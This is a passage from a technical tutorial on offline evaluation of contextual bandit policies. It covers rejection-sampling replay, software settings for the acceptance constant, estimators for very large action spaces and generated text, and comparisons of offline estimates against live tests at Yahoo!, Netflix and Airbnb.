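3. The wrong history can change the expected reward at step t by at most half of this. Scoring the step adds an error of at most ε/(1 − ε), because it may take more than 1/c events to keep one. The total for step t is at most εt/(1 − ε).
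4. Adding this up from t = 1 to T gives the bound.

The bound is too loose to use as an error margin. With T = 300 and ε = 0.001, it allows a bias of 0.15 in the average reward. But it shows that a distortion too small to matter over 10 steps could matter over 1,000.

For a fixed policy, DR-ns is much less sensitive to c. It scores each event before deciding whether to keep it, and a fixed policy doesn't learn from the kept events, so setting c too large causes almost no bias.

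#### What a single run can estimate

A single run can give a poor estimate of an algorithm's expected reward but an accurate estimate of the value of a related fixed policy. To build that policy, we save the algorithm's rule after each kept event. For each new visitor, we choose one of the saved rules at random, with probability equal to its share of C, and follow it. DR-ns's R/C estimates the value of this mixed policy with an error of order 1/√n, provided the importance weights are bounded and c doesn't become too small. A site that wanted a policy with a measured value could deploy the mixed policy, but it wouldn't learn any further.

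### Early tests of DR-ns

Dudík and colleagues tested the method on 40,000 news articles, each labelled with one or more of four categories. They treated choosing a category as an action, with a loss of 1 for a wrong choice. The simulated logging policy put most of its probability on correct categories and as little as about 0.01 on some wrong ones.

The first test used a fixed policy that chose its predicted category 90% of the time and a random category otherwise. The second used a learning version that started from 400 labelled articles and updated after every 15 of the next 300. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated loss, over 300 repetitions for the fixed policy and 50 for the learning one.

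| Method | Events kept, fixed policy | Error, fixed policy | Error, learning policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rejection | 264 | 0.0191 | 0.0179 |
| Direct method | – | 0.0151 | 0.0329 |
| DR-ns, c = smallest propensity | – | 0.0055 | 0.0156 |
| DR-ns, q = 0 | 523 | 0.0093 | 0.0129 |
| DR-ns, q = 0.01 | 3,375 | 0.0057 | 0.0089 |
| DR-ns, q = 0.05 | 4,279 | 0.0055 | 0.0123 |
| DR-ns, q = 0.1 | 4,375 | 0.0058 | 0.0946 |

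Plain rejection kept 264 of 20,000 events for the fixed policy, while DR-ns with q = 0.05 kept 4,279. DR-ns sampled from only half the events because it used the other half to fit the reward model.

For the fixed policy, DR-ns was accurate because it scored the rejected events, not because it kept more events. The version that held c at the smallest propensity had the same error, 0.0055, as the version with q = 0.05, though it kept fewer events. The error was larger at q = 0, probably because c starts at 1 and then falls sharply, which gives the first few events far too much weight.

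For the learning policy, a slightly larger c helped. Plain rejection could complete only one 300-step run from each log and could not complete a 500-step run. DR-ns with q = 0.01 completed many 300-step runs and had about half the error. But at q = 0.1 the error rose to 0.0946, more than five times plain rejection's, and almost all of it was bias. This is probably because the logging policy rarely chose wrong categories. With c too large, the kept events would include too few of the algorithm's own mistakes, so it would learn from a misleading history.

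The second study used real search traffic from July 2011. For each query, the system chose a web link, a news item or a film result for the top of the page. The reward was 1 for a click on the top result and −1 for a click on a lower one. Dudík and colleagues fitted a reward model to a million events and divided another 200,000 into ten test sets. The target was a fixed policy that always chose the result type with the highest predicted reward.

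Plain rejection kept about 900 of the 20,000 events in each set, and DR-ns with q = 0.1 kept about 13,000. The standard deviation across the ten sets was 4.8% of the estimated reward for plain rejection, 2.7% for IPS and 2.4% for DR-ns. DR-ns was twice as precise as plain rejection but only slightly more precise than IPS, which needs no rejection.

The figure of 900 is lower than expected. The smallest propensity in the log was 1/13, and a c of 1/13 should keep about 1,540 of the 20,000 events. Dudík and colleagues may have used a smaller c, or the recorded propensities may have been slightly wrong. They suspected imperfect logging because their estimates of the existing policy's reward were slightly off.

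The best q for the learning policy in these tests was 0.01, but finding it required knowing the policy's true value. Dudík and colleagues later wrote that how to choose q and c was an open question.

### How two software packages set c

Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source machine learning program, has an option, explore_eval, for testing learning algorithms on a log. *Offline Policy Evaluation Using the Command Line*, by maxpagels, recommends explore_eval for evaluating a model together with its exploration method, and ordinary IPS or doubly robust estimates for evaluating the model alone.

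Vowpal Wabbit's *Explore Eval* page calls c the "multiplier". The multiplier starts at 1 and falls to the smallest ratio p/π found so far, unless the user sets a fixed value. As in DR-ns with q = 0, c may therefore be too large early in the log. If the probability of keeping an event would exceed 1, the program keeps the event and gives it extra weight when the algorithm learns from it. The reported score is an IPS average over all events, including rejected ones.

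The older version 8.8.1 of Vowpal Wabbit calculates and prints the automatic multiplier in *explore_eval.cc* but never applies it. Only a value supplied by the user affects which events it keeps, and without one, c is in effect 1. In the three-action example, that version would keep all 59,500 matches and give them weights of 1.25, 6.7 and 20. The weighted totals would have the right proportions, but the algorithm would learn from 500 visitors as if they were 10,000. Setting the multiplier to 0.05 fixes this.

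Before the algorithm learns from a kept event, the code also replaces the logged propensity with the algorithm's own probability for that action, a step that is easy to miss in a home-made version. Many algorithms weight their updates by this probability, and on a live site it would be their own. Rejection sampling has already corrected for the logging policy, so passing on the logged propensity would correct for it twice.

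Coba, a Python package for bandit experiments, implements DR-ns in its *RejectionCB* class. The class's cpct setting corresponds to q and defaults to 0.005, so the results are slightly biased unless the user changes it to 0. By default, the starting value of c is a very cautious estimate from the data rather than 1. To score rejected events with the doubly robust estimator, the user has to set ope to "dr".

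Acceptance rates also affect comparisons between algorithms, because an algorithm that resembles the logging policy keeps more events to learn from, which can make it look better. Vowpal Wabbit's documentation recommends running every algorithm once, noting the smallest number of events any of them learned from, and then repeating all the runs with that number as the target. It warns that the method is "very data hungry".

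### Spotting a c that is too large

The safest choice for c is the smallest propensity the logging system could have used, which is valid for every algorithm. If the site set a minimum when it designed the log, nobody has to estimate c from the data. A c that is too small wastes events but causes no bias. Several checks can reveal one that is too large:

- **Keep probabilities above 1.** Count the events where c × π(a | x) / p exceeds 1. Vowpal Wabbit reports this as the violation count. A count of zero is reassuring only if the log is long enough to contain the rarest actions.
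- **An average learning weight above 1.** Vowpal Wabbit reports this too. In the three-action example with c = 1, the average would be 100,000/59,500, or 1.7.
- **An acceptance rate below c.** With a constant c, the share of events kept should be c, apart from chance. In the example with c = 0.15, we expect 15,000 kept events but get about 14,000. The standard deviation is only about 110, so this is clearly not chance. Wrong propensities can also cause a gap.
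- **A different mix of contexts.** The kept events should have the same share of young visitors, for instance, as the whole log. In the example with c = 0.15, the contexts where the policy chooses action 3 make up 10% of the log but only 3.6% of the kept events.

If c was too large only at the start of a run, the overall acceptance rate may look normal, but the algorithm will still have learned from a distorted sample when it had the least data. Finding a valid c in a first pass through the log, then restarting with that value fixed, avoids this. For a learning algorithm, the first pass should use the smallest propensity, because the smallest ratio from one run may be too large for another.

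## When there are too many actions

If a policy makes one definite choice per context, evaluating it can use only about one event in K from a uniform log, where K is the number of actions. That leaves enough data for a news page with 20 articles, but usually not for a shop with 100,000 products.

### How the log grows with K

The variance of the match average is K V(1 − V)/n, so a standard error of s requires n = K V(1 − V)/s² events. Suppose we want to estimate a 4% click rate with a standard error of 1% of itself, or 0.04 percentage points. Then

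n = K × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.0004² = 240,000 K.

The last column shows how long this takes for a large site that shows random choices to 10 million visitors a day.

| Actions K | Events needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a live test) | 240,000 | 35 minutes |
| 20 | 4.8 million | 12 hours |
| 1,000 | 240 million | 24 days |
| 100,000 | 24 billion | 6.6 years |

A small log can have too few matches long before K reaches 1,000. *Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, a notebook for the Python package contextualbandits, works through an example on a public dataset with 159 possible labels. Each label is an action, and the reward is 1 if the label is correct. The log has 4,395 events with uniformly random actions, so we expect about 28 matches. The new policy had 23 matches, three of them with a reward, which gives an estimate of 13.0%. This is close to the policy's true value of 14.5%, but an exact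 95% interval for 3 out of 23 runs from 3% to 34%. An older policy had 19 matches and an estimate of 58%, compared with a true value of 48%.

Looking for more matches in the existing system's own log can give a very wrong estimate. In the notebook, the older policy's log contains 551 matches for the new policy. Every match has a reward of 1, so the estimate is 100% for a policy whose true value is 14.5%. The older policy always chose the same action in a given context, so its log has no rewards for the new policy's choices where the two disagree.

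### Lists multiply the actions

Many systems choose several items at once. If a page shows three articles in order from a pool of 20, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible lists. With five articles there are 1,860,480. If the reward depends on the whole list, each list is a separate action, and by the calculation above, the evaluation needs 1.6 billion events for three positions and about 450 billion for five.

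### No estimator avoids the cost without an assumption

Wang and colleagues asked how well any estimator could do if it had to work for every possible pattern of rewards. They fix the visitors, the logging policy and the target policy, and let an adversary choose the rewards. The only limits are that the average reward of an action lies between 0 and R(x, a) and its variance is at most σ²(x, a). If exact contexts never repeat and n is large enough, every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least

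( E[w² σ²] + E[w² R²] ) / (700 n).

On a uniform log with a deterministic policy, E[w²] = K, so this bound grows in proportion to K. The worst-case error of IPS is at most the same expression without the 700. The 700 makes the bound far too loose to use as an error margin, but the bound still shows that no estimator can avoid the growth with K in general.

The R² term arises because rewards can look random even when they are not. The adversary can decide in advance, by tossing a biased coin for each visitor and article, whether that visitor would click on that article. Clicking then involves no chance, but each visitor appears only once, so the analyst can't distinguish these fixed decisions from noise. The coin's bias can also differ between the articles π would choose and the others, and then only the matching events are informative.

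If the same contexts appear often enough, the R² term drops out, because the analyst can learn the average reward of each action in each context. The noise term, E[w² σ²], remains, and for rare clicks it accounts for most of the variance. To reduce it, the analyst has to use clicks on one action to learn about another. The methods below all assume some connection between actions that makes this possible, and the accuracy of each depends on how well its assumption holds.

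### Weights for groups of actions

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, calculate weights from features of the actions instead of the actions themselves. They call the method marginalised IPS, or MIPS. The simplest feature is a group, such as the topic of an article. Add up each policy's probabilities within a group g:

π(g | x) = Σ π(a | x) and p(g | x) = Σ p(a | x), with both sums over the actions in g.

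The estimate uses the ratio for the group of the logged action:

V̂_MIPS = (1/n) Σ w_g r, where w_g = π(g | x) / p(g | x).

The estimator is unbiased under two conditions. The logging policy must give positive probability to every group the target policy might choose from, which is easier to satisfy than ordinary overlap. There must also be *no direct effect*, meaning that for a given context and group, the average reward is the same whichever action in the group the visitor sees.

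Suppose a site has 1,000 articles split evenly into 10 topics, and its log comes from choosing articles uniformly at random. A deterministic policy's choice matches the logged article in one event in 1,000 and the logged topic in one event in ten. Matching by topic instead of article therefore reduces the mean squared weight from 1,000 to 10, and the 240 million events in the table above to 2.4 million.

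However, articles on the same topic are rarely equally popular. Suppose the policy picks articles with a click rate of 6% from topics whose average is 4%. MIPS then converges to 4%, because its long-run estimate is

E[ Σ π(g | x) × (average reward in g under the logging policy) ], with the sum over all groups.

This is the value of a policy that picks the topic as π does and then picks the article within that topic as the logging policy does. Two policies that always choose the same topics get the same estimate, even if one picks the best article in each topic and the other picks the worst.

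The biased estimate can still be more accurate than the match average on a short log. In this example, the biased estimate is off by about 2 points at any reasonable log size. The standard error of the match average falls below 2 points only once the log has about 140,000 events.

#### Testing the groups

Saito and Joachims say that it is hard to verify from the log alone whether there is a direct effect. A large uniform log does allow a partial test. With a million events, each of the 1,000 articles appears about 1,000 times, so chance alone gives their measured click rates a standard deviation of 0.62 points around the topic average. If the true rates also vary by 0.3 points, the variance of the measured rates will be 23% higher than chance alone would produce. With this many articles, that variance fluctuates by only about 4.5% by chance, so we can detect the differences between articles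 even though we can't measure any one article well. The test misses an article that appeals to young visitors and puts off older ones equally, so it is worth repeating for each type of visitor.

Finer features reduce the bias but increase the variance. If the features identify each action exactly, MIPS is the same as IPS. Saito and Joachims ran a simulation with 1,000 actions and 20 yes-or-no features that together determined the average reward. MIPS had the lowest error when they withheld four of the features, although this violated the second condition. They recommend choosing the features with SLOPE, the method described earlier for choosing a cap on the weights.

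In another of their simulations, with 10,000 events, the mean squared error of IPS was 1.4 times that of MIPS when there were 10 actions and 12.4 times when there were 5,000. The error of IPS grew more than 300-fold between these two settings, so the error of MIPS must have grown about 30-fold. On 100,000 events from a fashion shop with 240 items, MIPS with SLOPE was more accurate than IPS in about 80% of resampled logs. Without SLOPE, MIPS did about as well as IPS.

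### A reward model for the differences within groups

Group weights can't distinguish between articles on the same topic, but a reward model can. Saito, Ren and Joachims (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling*, combine the two in an estimator called OffCEM:

V̂_OffCEM = (1/n) Σ [ w_g (r − r̂(a, x)) + Σₐ π(a | x) r̂(a, x) ].

This is the doubly robust estimator with group weights. With overlap between groups, it is unbiased if the model gets the differences within each group right:

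r̂(a, x) − r̂(b, x) = μ(a, x) − μ(b, x) for any two actions a and b in the same group.

Saito and colleagues call this condition *local correctness*. The model can still be wrong about how popular a whole topic is. If every prediction for a topic is 3 points too high, the second part of the formula is too high wherever π chooses that topic, and the weighted correction removes the same amount on average.

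The errors below are in percentage points and come from the example with 1,000 articles. The group methods divide by the total weight, as the self-normalised estimator does.

| Estimator | Long-run estimate (true value 6%) | Root mean squared error, 100,000 events | Root mean squared error, 1 million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match average | 6% | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Group weights | 4% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
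| Group weights, model finds half the difference | 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Group weights, model finds the whole difference | 6% | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The last row is hard to achieve, because the log holds the least information about individual articles. With 100,000 events, each article has about 100 events and four clicks. The model therefore has to learn how an article's popularity depends on features such as its headline or author, and apply that to articles with few clicks of their own.

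Saito and colleagues first train the model to predict differences between actions in the same group, which reduces bias. They then fit a baseline for each group to reduce variance. They show that the remaining bias is small if π and the logging policy choose similarly within groups, even if they choose very different groups.

A reward model can also share information between actions without weights. Aouali developed one in which a few hidden factors determine the parameters of all the actions. The gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if some actions never appear in the log. This guarantee is an average over problems drawn from the model's assumptions, so it does not apply if those assumptions are wrong.

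### Learning the features from the log

When there are no useful topics or categories, the features can be learned from the log. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) fits a linear reward model to the log and uses the model's learned parameters for each action as features for MIPS. These features are the same for every visitor. Chandak, Liu and Lee argue in *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2025) that this can be a serious limitation. For example, the same dose of adrenaline can save one patient and kill another.

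Their method, CAEL-MIPS, trains a neural network on the context and the action together. It minimises

prediction error + α × (bound on bias) + β × (bound on variance).

Features that identify the action lower the bias bound, while features that many actions share lower the variance bound. The resulting features go into the MIPS formula, and the estimate is unbiased under the same two conditions as before.

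Chandak and colleagues tested CAEL-MIPS in simulations with 50 to 1,500 actions, where it had a lower mean squared error than IPS, the direct method and the earlier method with linear features. They deliberately made the rewards nonlinear, which put the earlier method at a disadvantage. On 10,000 events from the fashion shop with 240 items, CAEL-MIPS beat IPS in more than 75% of 30 runs, and in about 40% of runs its squared error was less than a tenth of IPS's. But IPS is easy to beat on such a log, because it contains only about 42 events per item.

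The bias bound is hard to compute with many actions because it compares every pair, about 500,000 pairs per event with 1,000 actions and 5 billion with 100,000. The published algorithm also learns the features and calculates the estimate on the same log, so overfitting can bias the result. Using separate parts of the log for the two steps, as with a reward model, would avoid this.

### Smoothing over similar actions

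Groups have sharp borders, so two almost identical products may end up in different groups. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Policy Convolution* (2023) instead smooths both policies over similar actions. In the version that Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, give, N(a) is the set of actions within a chosen distance of a, including a itself, and the weight is

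w_N = π(N(a) | x) / p(N(a) | x).

Each probability is the sum over the actions in N(a). A larger distance gives smaller weights and more bias. The method relies on similar actions having similar rewards, but this version can still be biased when they do.

Suppose a shop offers discounts of 5%, 10% or 15% at random, and 6% of customers buy, whatever the discount. Discounts 5 points apart are neighbours. For a policy that always offers 10%, the weights on logged offers of 5%, 10% and 15% are 1.5, 1 and 1.5, which average 1.33, so the estimate is 8% instead of 6%. For a policy that always offers 5%, the weights are 1.5, 1 and 0, and the estimate is 5%. The middle discount looks better only because it has more neighbours. Dividing each estimate by its average weight corrects both to 6%.

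*Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Policy Convolution* reports experiments in which smoothing reduced the mean squared error by a factor of up to 100,000, or about 300 for the root mean squared error. The gains were largest when there were many actions, the policies were very different, or overlap was missing. The standard estimators also do worst in these cases, so a large improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the estimate is accurate enough to use.

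### One weight per position in a list

For lists, the usual assumption is that each position contributes separately to the reward. With m positions,

μ(a, x) = μ₁(a₁, x) + … + μ_m(a_m, x),

where a_j is the item in position j. This is plausible if the reward is the total number of clicks and the other items don't affect whether a visitor clicks on a given one. The *pseudoinverse estimator* uses this assumption to evaluate a policy without matching whole lists. It has a simple form if the logging policy draws the item for each position independently:

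V̂_PI = (1/n) Σ (w₁ + … + w_m − (m − 1)) r,

where w_j is the target policy's probability of the logged item in position j, divided by the logging policy's probability of that item there.

Suppose each of three positions has its own pool of 20 articles, and the logged articles were chosen uniformly at random. A deterministic policy's list matches the whole logged list in one of every 8,000 events on average. The combined weight in V̂_PI is 58 if all three positions match, 38 if two do, 18 if one does, and −2 if none do. The mean square of this weight is 1 + 3 × 19 = 58, compared with 8,000 for a weight that requires the whole list to match. For an outcome with a 4% rate, this reduces the number of logged events needed for a 1% relative standard error from 1.9 billion to about 14 million.

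The assumption fails when items affect one another. Say a page has two such positions, and 4% of visitors click on something. A report on last night's match adds 3 percentage points in either position, but two reports on the same match together also add only 3. A policy that shows both has a true click rate of 7%, but the pseudoinverse estimate averages 9.7%. The estimate is too high because the two reports appear together in only one event in 400, and the other events are consistent with their effects adding up.

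A simple test is to compare the estimated and actual averages for pairs of items that appear together. With 20 articles per position, every pair appears about 2,500 times in a log of a million events.

### New actions

Group weights can give an estimate for an action added after logging, as long as the log covers its group. But this assumes a new article is as good as the old ones on the same topic. Saito and Joachims simulated logs in which up to 900 of 1,000 actions never appeared. MIPS with exact weights was unaffected, but the features in that simulation completely determined the rewards.

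*Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) treats a new action as a new combination of familiar features. Its example is a film thumbnail, described by the characters it shows and the position and size of the title. If each feature contributes separately to the reward, as each position does in a list, the log can provide information about a combination it doesn't contain.

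For this to work, the contributions must be additive, every feature value must appear in the log, and the features must vary separately in the log. They state only the first two conditions. Suppose every thumbnail of a man had a large title, every thumbnail of a woman had a small one, and only the first kind got clicks. It's impossible to tell from this log whether the man or the large title attracted the clicks, so the log can't be used to predict the click rate of a thumbnail with a man and a small title.

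Their method for learning policies, PONA, relaxes the assumption by letting a few chosen features interact, as long as the log contains every combination of those features. It uses a weight κ to mix the resulting estimate of how to improve the policy with a doubly robust estimate, which works better for existing actions.

PONA was tested on data from a video app where nearly all the rewards for 1,411 users and 3,327 videos are known. The videos were grouped into 117 actions. PONA did about as well overall as learning with the doubly robust estimator, which never chose a new action. PONA also picked better new actions than the alternatives. A reward model based on the same features and a method that assumed fully separate contributions were no better than random at choosing among new actions, so the additive assumption seems doubtful for these videos.

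This evidence concerns learning and does not solve the problem of evaluation. Kishimoto and colleagues suggest choosing κ by estimating each policy's value on held-out data with IPS or the doubly robust estimator. But IPS gives new actions a value of zero, so it would favour policies that avoid them, and the doubly robust estimator would rely entirely on its reward model to value them.

### Learning a policy is a different problem

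Learning from a log usually means searching for the policy with the highest estimated value. Aouali and Sakhi found that, with very many actions, a more accurate estimator often doesn't produce a better policy, because the search is a larger problem than the estimator's error. They proved that for the usual estimators the search can stall for a number of steps proportional to K, and that the number of poor solutions where it can get stuck may grow exponentially with K.

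They recommend maximising a weighted log-likelihood instead:

(1/n) Σ g(r, p) log π(a | x).

The weight g is larger for events with higher rewards. One choice is r / max(p, τ), where τ limits the effect of very small propensities. For a common class of simple policies, this function has no poor local solutions, which makes the search much more reliable.

They compared the two approaches on data about films (60,000 actions), live streams (200,000) and books (1 million). The log-likelihood methods learned better policies on all three datasets. The other methods were highly sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. In one comparison, two methods had the same best policy in theory, but the one that searched only over groups of actions did consistently better than the one that searched over all actions.

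Aouali and Sakhi point out that the log-likelihood is useless as an estimate of V(π). Its errors were too large to fit on the same chart as the other methods' errors. A site can train a policy this way, but it still needs one of the estimators above, or a live test, to find out how good the policy is.

### Generated text as an action

When a language model writes a headline or a reply, there is no list of actions. A ten-word headline with only five plausible choices for each word has about 10 million versions, so a new system will rarely produce a text that is in the log.

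Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, deal with this by grouping texts into a small number of *codes*, which are meant to capture broad strategies such as a style of reply. Their method, PolicyLift, has three stages:

1. Train a model to assign each logged text to a code. The codes should help to predict the reward, and each should occur in a wide range of contexts.
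2. Learn which code to use in each context, considering only codes that the old system produces there with a probability of at least τ.
3. For a new visitor, choose a code and have the old system write drafts until one has that code. Use that draft.

The third stage removes the main weakness of group weights. MIPS in effect scores a policy that chooses the group as π does and the action within it as the logging policy does. PolicyLift deploys that policy, so texts with the same code don't need to have the same reward. The same method would work for articles if we chose the topic with the new policy and then drew an article from it with the logging policy's probabilities.

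The new system needs extra drafts. If the old system produces a code 5% of the time, it takes 20 drafts on average to get one with that code. The new system also can't write anything the old one wouldn't have written, or learn which of two texts with the same code is better. If another model writes the texts instead, the guarantee no longer holds, and the new system can be worse than the old one.

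On a benchmark of personalised film descriptions, PolicyLift raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. Two methods that were also given the prompt that produced each text reached 0.227 and 0.268. On a headline benchmark, the learned codes improved the reward by 0.048 and random codes by 0.040, a difference within the margin of error, so the grouping may have contributed little there. All of these rewards came from simulators, and real readers might respond differently.

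### When to narrow the choice or run a live test

Live tests make better use of traffic than a log when the number of policies to compare is smaller than the mean squared weight. With 1,000 actions, a uniform log and ten deterministic policies, live tests give each policy 100 times as many effective visitors as the log does. The log can be better for comparing two very similar policies, but with 1,000 actions they would have to choose the same action for at least 99.8% of visitors.

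This leads to the following procedure:

1. **Calculate E[w²] for the policies to be tested, and the size of log they need.** If that is affordable, use the plain estimate.
2. **Otherwise, narrow the set of actions.** If every policy would pick from the 20 articles that a model ranks highest for the visitor, randomising among those 20 reduces the log from 240 million events to 4.8 million. The log then says nothing about the other 980 articles.
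3. **If the set can't be narrowed, use groups or features, and test the assumption.** Check for differences within groups, and repeat the estimate with finer groups. If the estimate changes by more than chance would explain, the coarser groups are biasing it.
4. **Run a live test if the possible bias is as large as the difference that matters.** In the example with 1,000 articles, group weights were wrong by 2 points, so they can't settle whether a policy is 0.2 points better than another. The same applies to new actions and generated text if the only evidence is a model's prediction.

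When there are too many candidate policies to test live and too many actions to get precise estimates from the log, evaluators can still use the log to rule out the clearly bad policies and then test the remaining few live.

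## Checking the estimate against live traffic

The proofs guarantee an unbiased estimate only if their assumptions hold, and no real site satisfies them exactly. To find out how much this matters, researchers have run the same policies live and compared the results with the offline estimates.

### The Yahoo! test of November 2009

Li and colleagues published such a comparison for the Yahoo! front page in 2011. They used browser cookies to divide visitors into groups. One group saw articles chosen uniformly at random from the roughly 20 available at any moment, which produced about 40 million events between 1 and 10 November 2009. A second group saw the article with the highest estimated click rate, and an algorithm updated those estimates every five minutes.

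The researchers listed the winning article for each five-minute interval and treated this list as a policy. They scored it on the random log by keeping only the events that matched it, then compared the result with the second group's actual clicks. Both groups visited during the same ten days, so the same articles were available to each.

Repeated views would have made a direct comparison unfair. A winning article usually stayed in the slot for a while, so visitors in the second group saw it repeatedly, which made them less likely to click. Visitors in the random group usually saw a different article each time. Li and colleagues therefore counted *distinct views*, treating consecutive views of the same article by the same visitor as one. If somebody loaded the page five times, saw the same article each time and clicked once, that counted as one click from one view instead of five.

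After this correction, the offline and live click rates were very close, both for individual articles and for the whole policy on each day. The article comparison included only articles with more than 20,000 live views. If the click rate was 4% (the paper reports rates only as multiples of a hidden constant), 20,000 views give a standard error of about 3.5% of the rate, so the test couldn't have revealed a bias of one or two percent for a single article. The daily comparison was more precise because the random log had about 200,000 matches a day, which gives a standard error of about 1.1% of the rate.

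The gap between the offline and live rates shrank roughly as 1/√T. Any fixed bias would eventually have stopped this decline.

This was a fairly easy test, however. The policy showed everybody the same article at any given time, so the result provides little evidence about personalised policies. The researchers also took the list of winners from the live system, so the policy didn't have to learn during the replay.

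### Learning algorithms and the use of ratios

Li and colleagues then compared three models that updated their estimates as clicks arrived. The simplest showed everyone the article with the highest estimated click rate. The second did this separately for each of 18 visitor groups defined by age and gender. The third used logistic regression to predict each article's click rate from the visitor's features.

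They could not compare click rates directly because of the unlogged business rules that sometimes forced an article into the live slot. The effect of these rules varied from day to day. The researchers therefore calculated, for each model and day,

ρ = offline click rate / live click rate.

If the rules multiply every model's live click rate by the same factor on a given day, all the models have the same ρ that day. Plotting one model's ratios against another's then gives a line with slope 1, even if the factor changes daily.

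| Simplest model compared with | Period | Live views per model per day | Slope | Standard deviation around the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender groups | 3–18 May 2009 (16 days) | about 2 million | 1.019 | 0.056 |
| Logistic regression | 22 May–8 June 2010 (18 days) | 2–3 million | 1.113 | 0.075 |

To see what a slope means for ranking, take two models A and B:

offline A / offline B = (ρ_A / ρ_B) × (live A / live B).

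A slope of 1.019 leaves the comparison almost unchanged. If the second line passes close to the origin, its slope of 1.113 means that one model's ratio was about 11% higher than the other's. If A is really 5% better than B, the offline comparison could then show A 17% ahead or 6% behind, depending on which has the higher ratio.

Li and colleagues attribute the differences between offline and live results to the business rules and faults in the live system, such as delayed model updates and time-outs when fetching visitors' features. Time-outs should hurt the logistic model most because it relies on those features, so the offline test may have overstated its live performance.

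Business rules can also affect good policies more than bad ones. Suppose editors fill the slot 20% of the time with an article that has a 2% click rate. Policies with offline click rates of 4% and 5% then get 3.6% and 4.4% live. The order is the same, but the better policy's lead falls from 25% to 22%, because its offline rate is 1.14 times its live rate, compared with 1.11 times for the other policy.

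Li and colleagues conclude that offline evaluation can reliably compare models despite such rules. Their data support this for large differences, but not for differences of a few percent, and they tested only two pairs of models. It is also unclear how well the comparison tests exploration, because the live models learned from the random group's clicks. The models' own choices therefore influenced their learning less than a typical bandit algorithm's choices do.

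In *An Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Generalized Linear Models* (2012), Li, Chu and colleagues argued that replay should be standard practice for comparing bandit algorithms on real problems.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Netflix chooses which picture or video preview to show each member for a title. In *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) scored new models by IPS on randomised traffic with logged propensities, then tested them live for at least four weeks. Artwork appears in five formats, so the offline column gives a range for the artwork models.

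| New model | Offline gain | Live gain |
|---|---|---|
| Artwork: add image features | −0.3% to +1.1% | −0.03%, not significant |
| Artwork: one model for all formats | −0.3% to +2.2% | +0.02%, not significant |
| Artwork: both changes | −0.1% to +5.7% | +0.127%, significant |
| Previews: add visual features | +0.332% | +0.187%, significant |
| Previews: add visual, audio and text features | +0.380% | +0.193%, significant |

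The artwork model with the largest offline gains was the only one of the three with a clear live gain. No one could have predicted the size of that gain from the offline results, partly because the offline reward was an interaction with the chosen picture or preview, such as playing the title, while the live figures measured discovery or streaming across the service.

Kong and colleagues also point out that the two preview models ranked in the same order offline and live. This is weak evidence, because the models' live gains differ by only 0.006 percentage points. If a gain of 0.187% only just reaches the reported p < 0.02, its standard error is about 0.08 points, so the order could easily be due to chance.

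Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* that offline evaluation at Airbnb took only one to two hours but was too inaccurate for choosing what to test live. They added *interleaving*, which merges the results of two ranking algorithms into one list, alternating between them, and records which algorithm supplied the listing the visitor books. In 29 cases with a matching full live test, interleaving and the full test agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.6. Interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the full test's traffic.

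A second method computed both rankings for every search but displayed only one. Across 30 experiments, its correlation with full live tests was 0.65. Noise in the full tests would keep the correlations below 1 even if the quick methods were perfect. Still, a quick comparison can mislead even when it uses live visitors. One new ranking, which gave up some appeal to serve a second goal, showed no loss of bookings in a full test but did badly in interleaving, because visitors saw its listings beside more attractive ones from the old ranking.

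#### Why the order can be better than the values

An offline comparison can pick the better policy more often than a live test, even when its estimate of each policy is less accurate. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, showed this with the video-app data described earlier, in which nearly all the rewards are known. They simulated 10,000 tests of two similar policies and picked the worse one 27.5% of the time when comparing the averages of two separate groups of visitors, but only 9.1% of the time when comparing two scores from a single log.

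The individual offline scores varied more, but their errors partly cancelled when the policies were compared, as in the paired intervals described earlier. This advantage disappears when the policies are very different. The simulation used independent visitors and correct propensities, so it measured only chance error.

*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* uses logs of old A/B tests to decide whether to launch an adaptive policy and which one to choose. It checks those choices in a simulation and suggests live experiments as future work.

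### How the assumptions fail, and the symptoms

Some departures from the theory leave recognisable patterns in the results.

| What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Visitors tire of a repeated article | The live click rate is below the offline one, and the gap grows with the number of times people have seen the article |
| Business rules override the policy | The ratio of offline to live results changes from day to day, but in much the same way for every policy |
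| Articles or tastes change | Estimates for the same policy from different weeks differ by more than chance would explain |
| Rewards arrive late | Estimates for recent days keep rising, or early and final rewards rank the actions differently |
| One visitor's result affects another's | The measured gain changes as the new policy gets a larger share of traffic |

**Repeated articles.** Counting distinct views fixed the comparison at Yahoo!, but it changes the quantity being estimated. A site that wants to estimate clicks per page load still has to account for visitors getting bored with an article they have already seen. A random log contains little information about this because it rarely shows a visitor the same article many times. With 20 articles, a visitor who loads the page five times has a 1 in 160,000 chance of seeing the same article every time.

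In principle, weighting a visitor's whole sequence of events accounts for boredom. Sakhi and colleagues tried this on simulated users who lose interest when a system keeps recommending the same item. Ordinary importance weighting did better than a standard A/B test when each user received one recommendation, but it became unstable with longer sequences.

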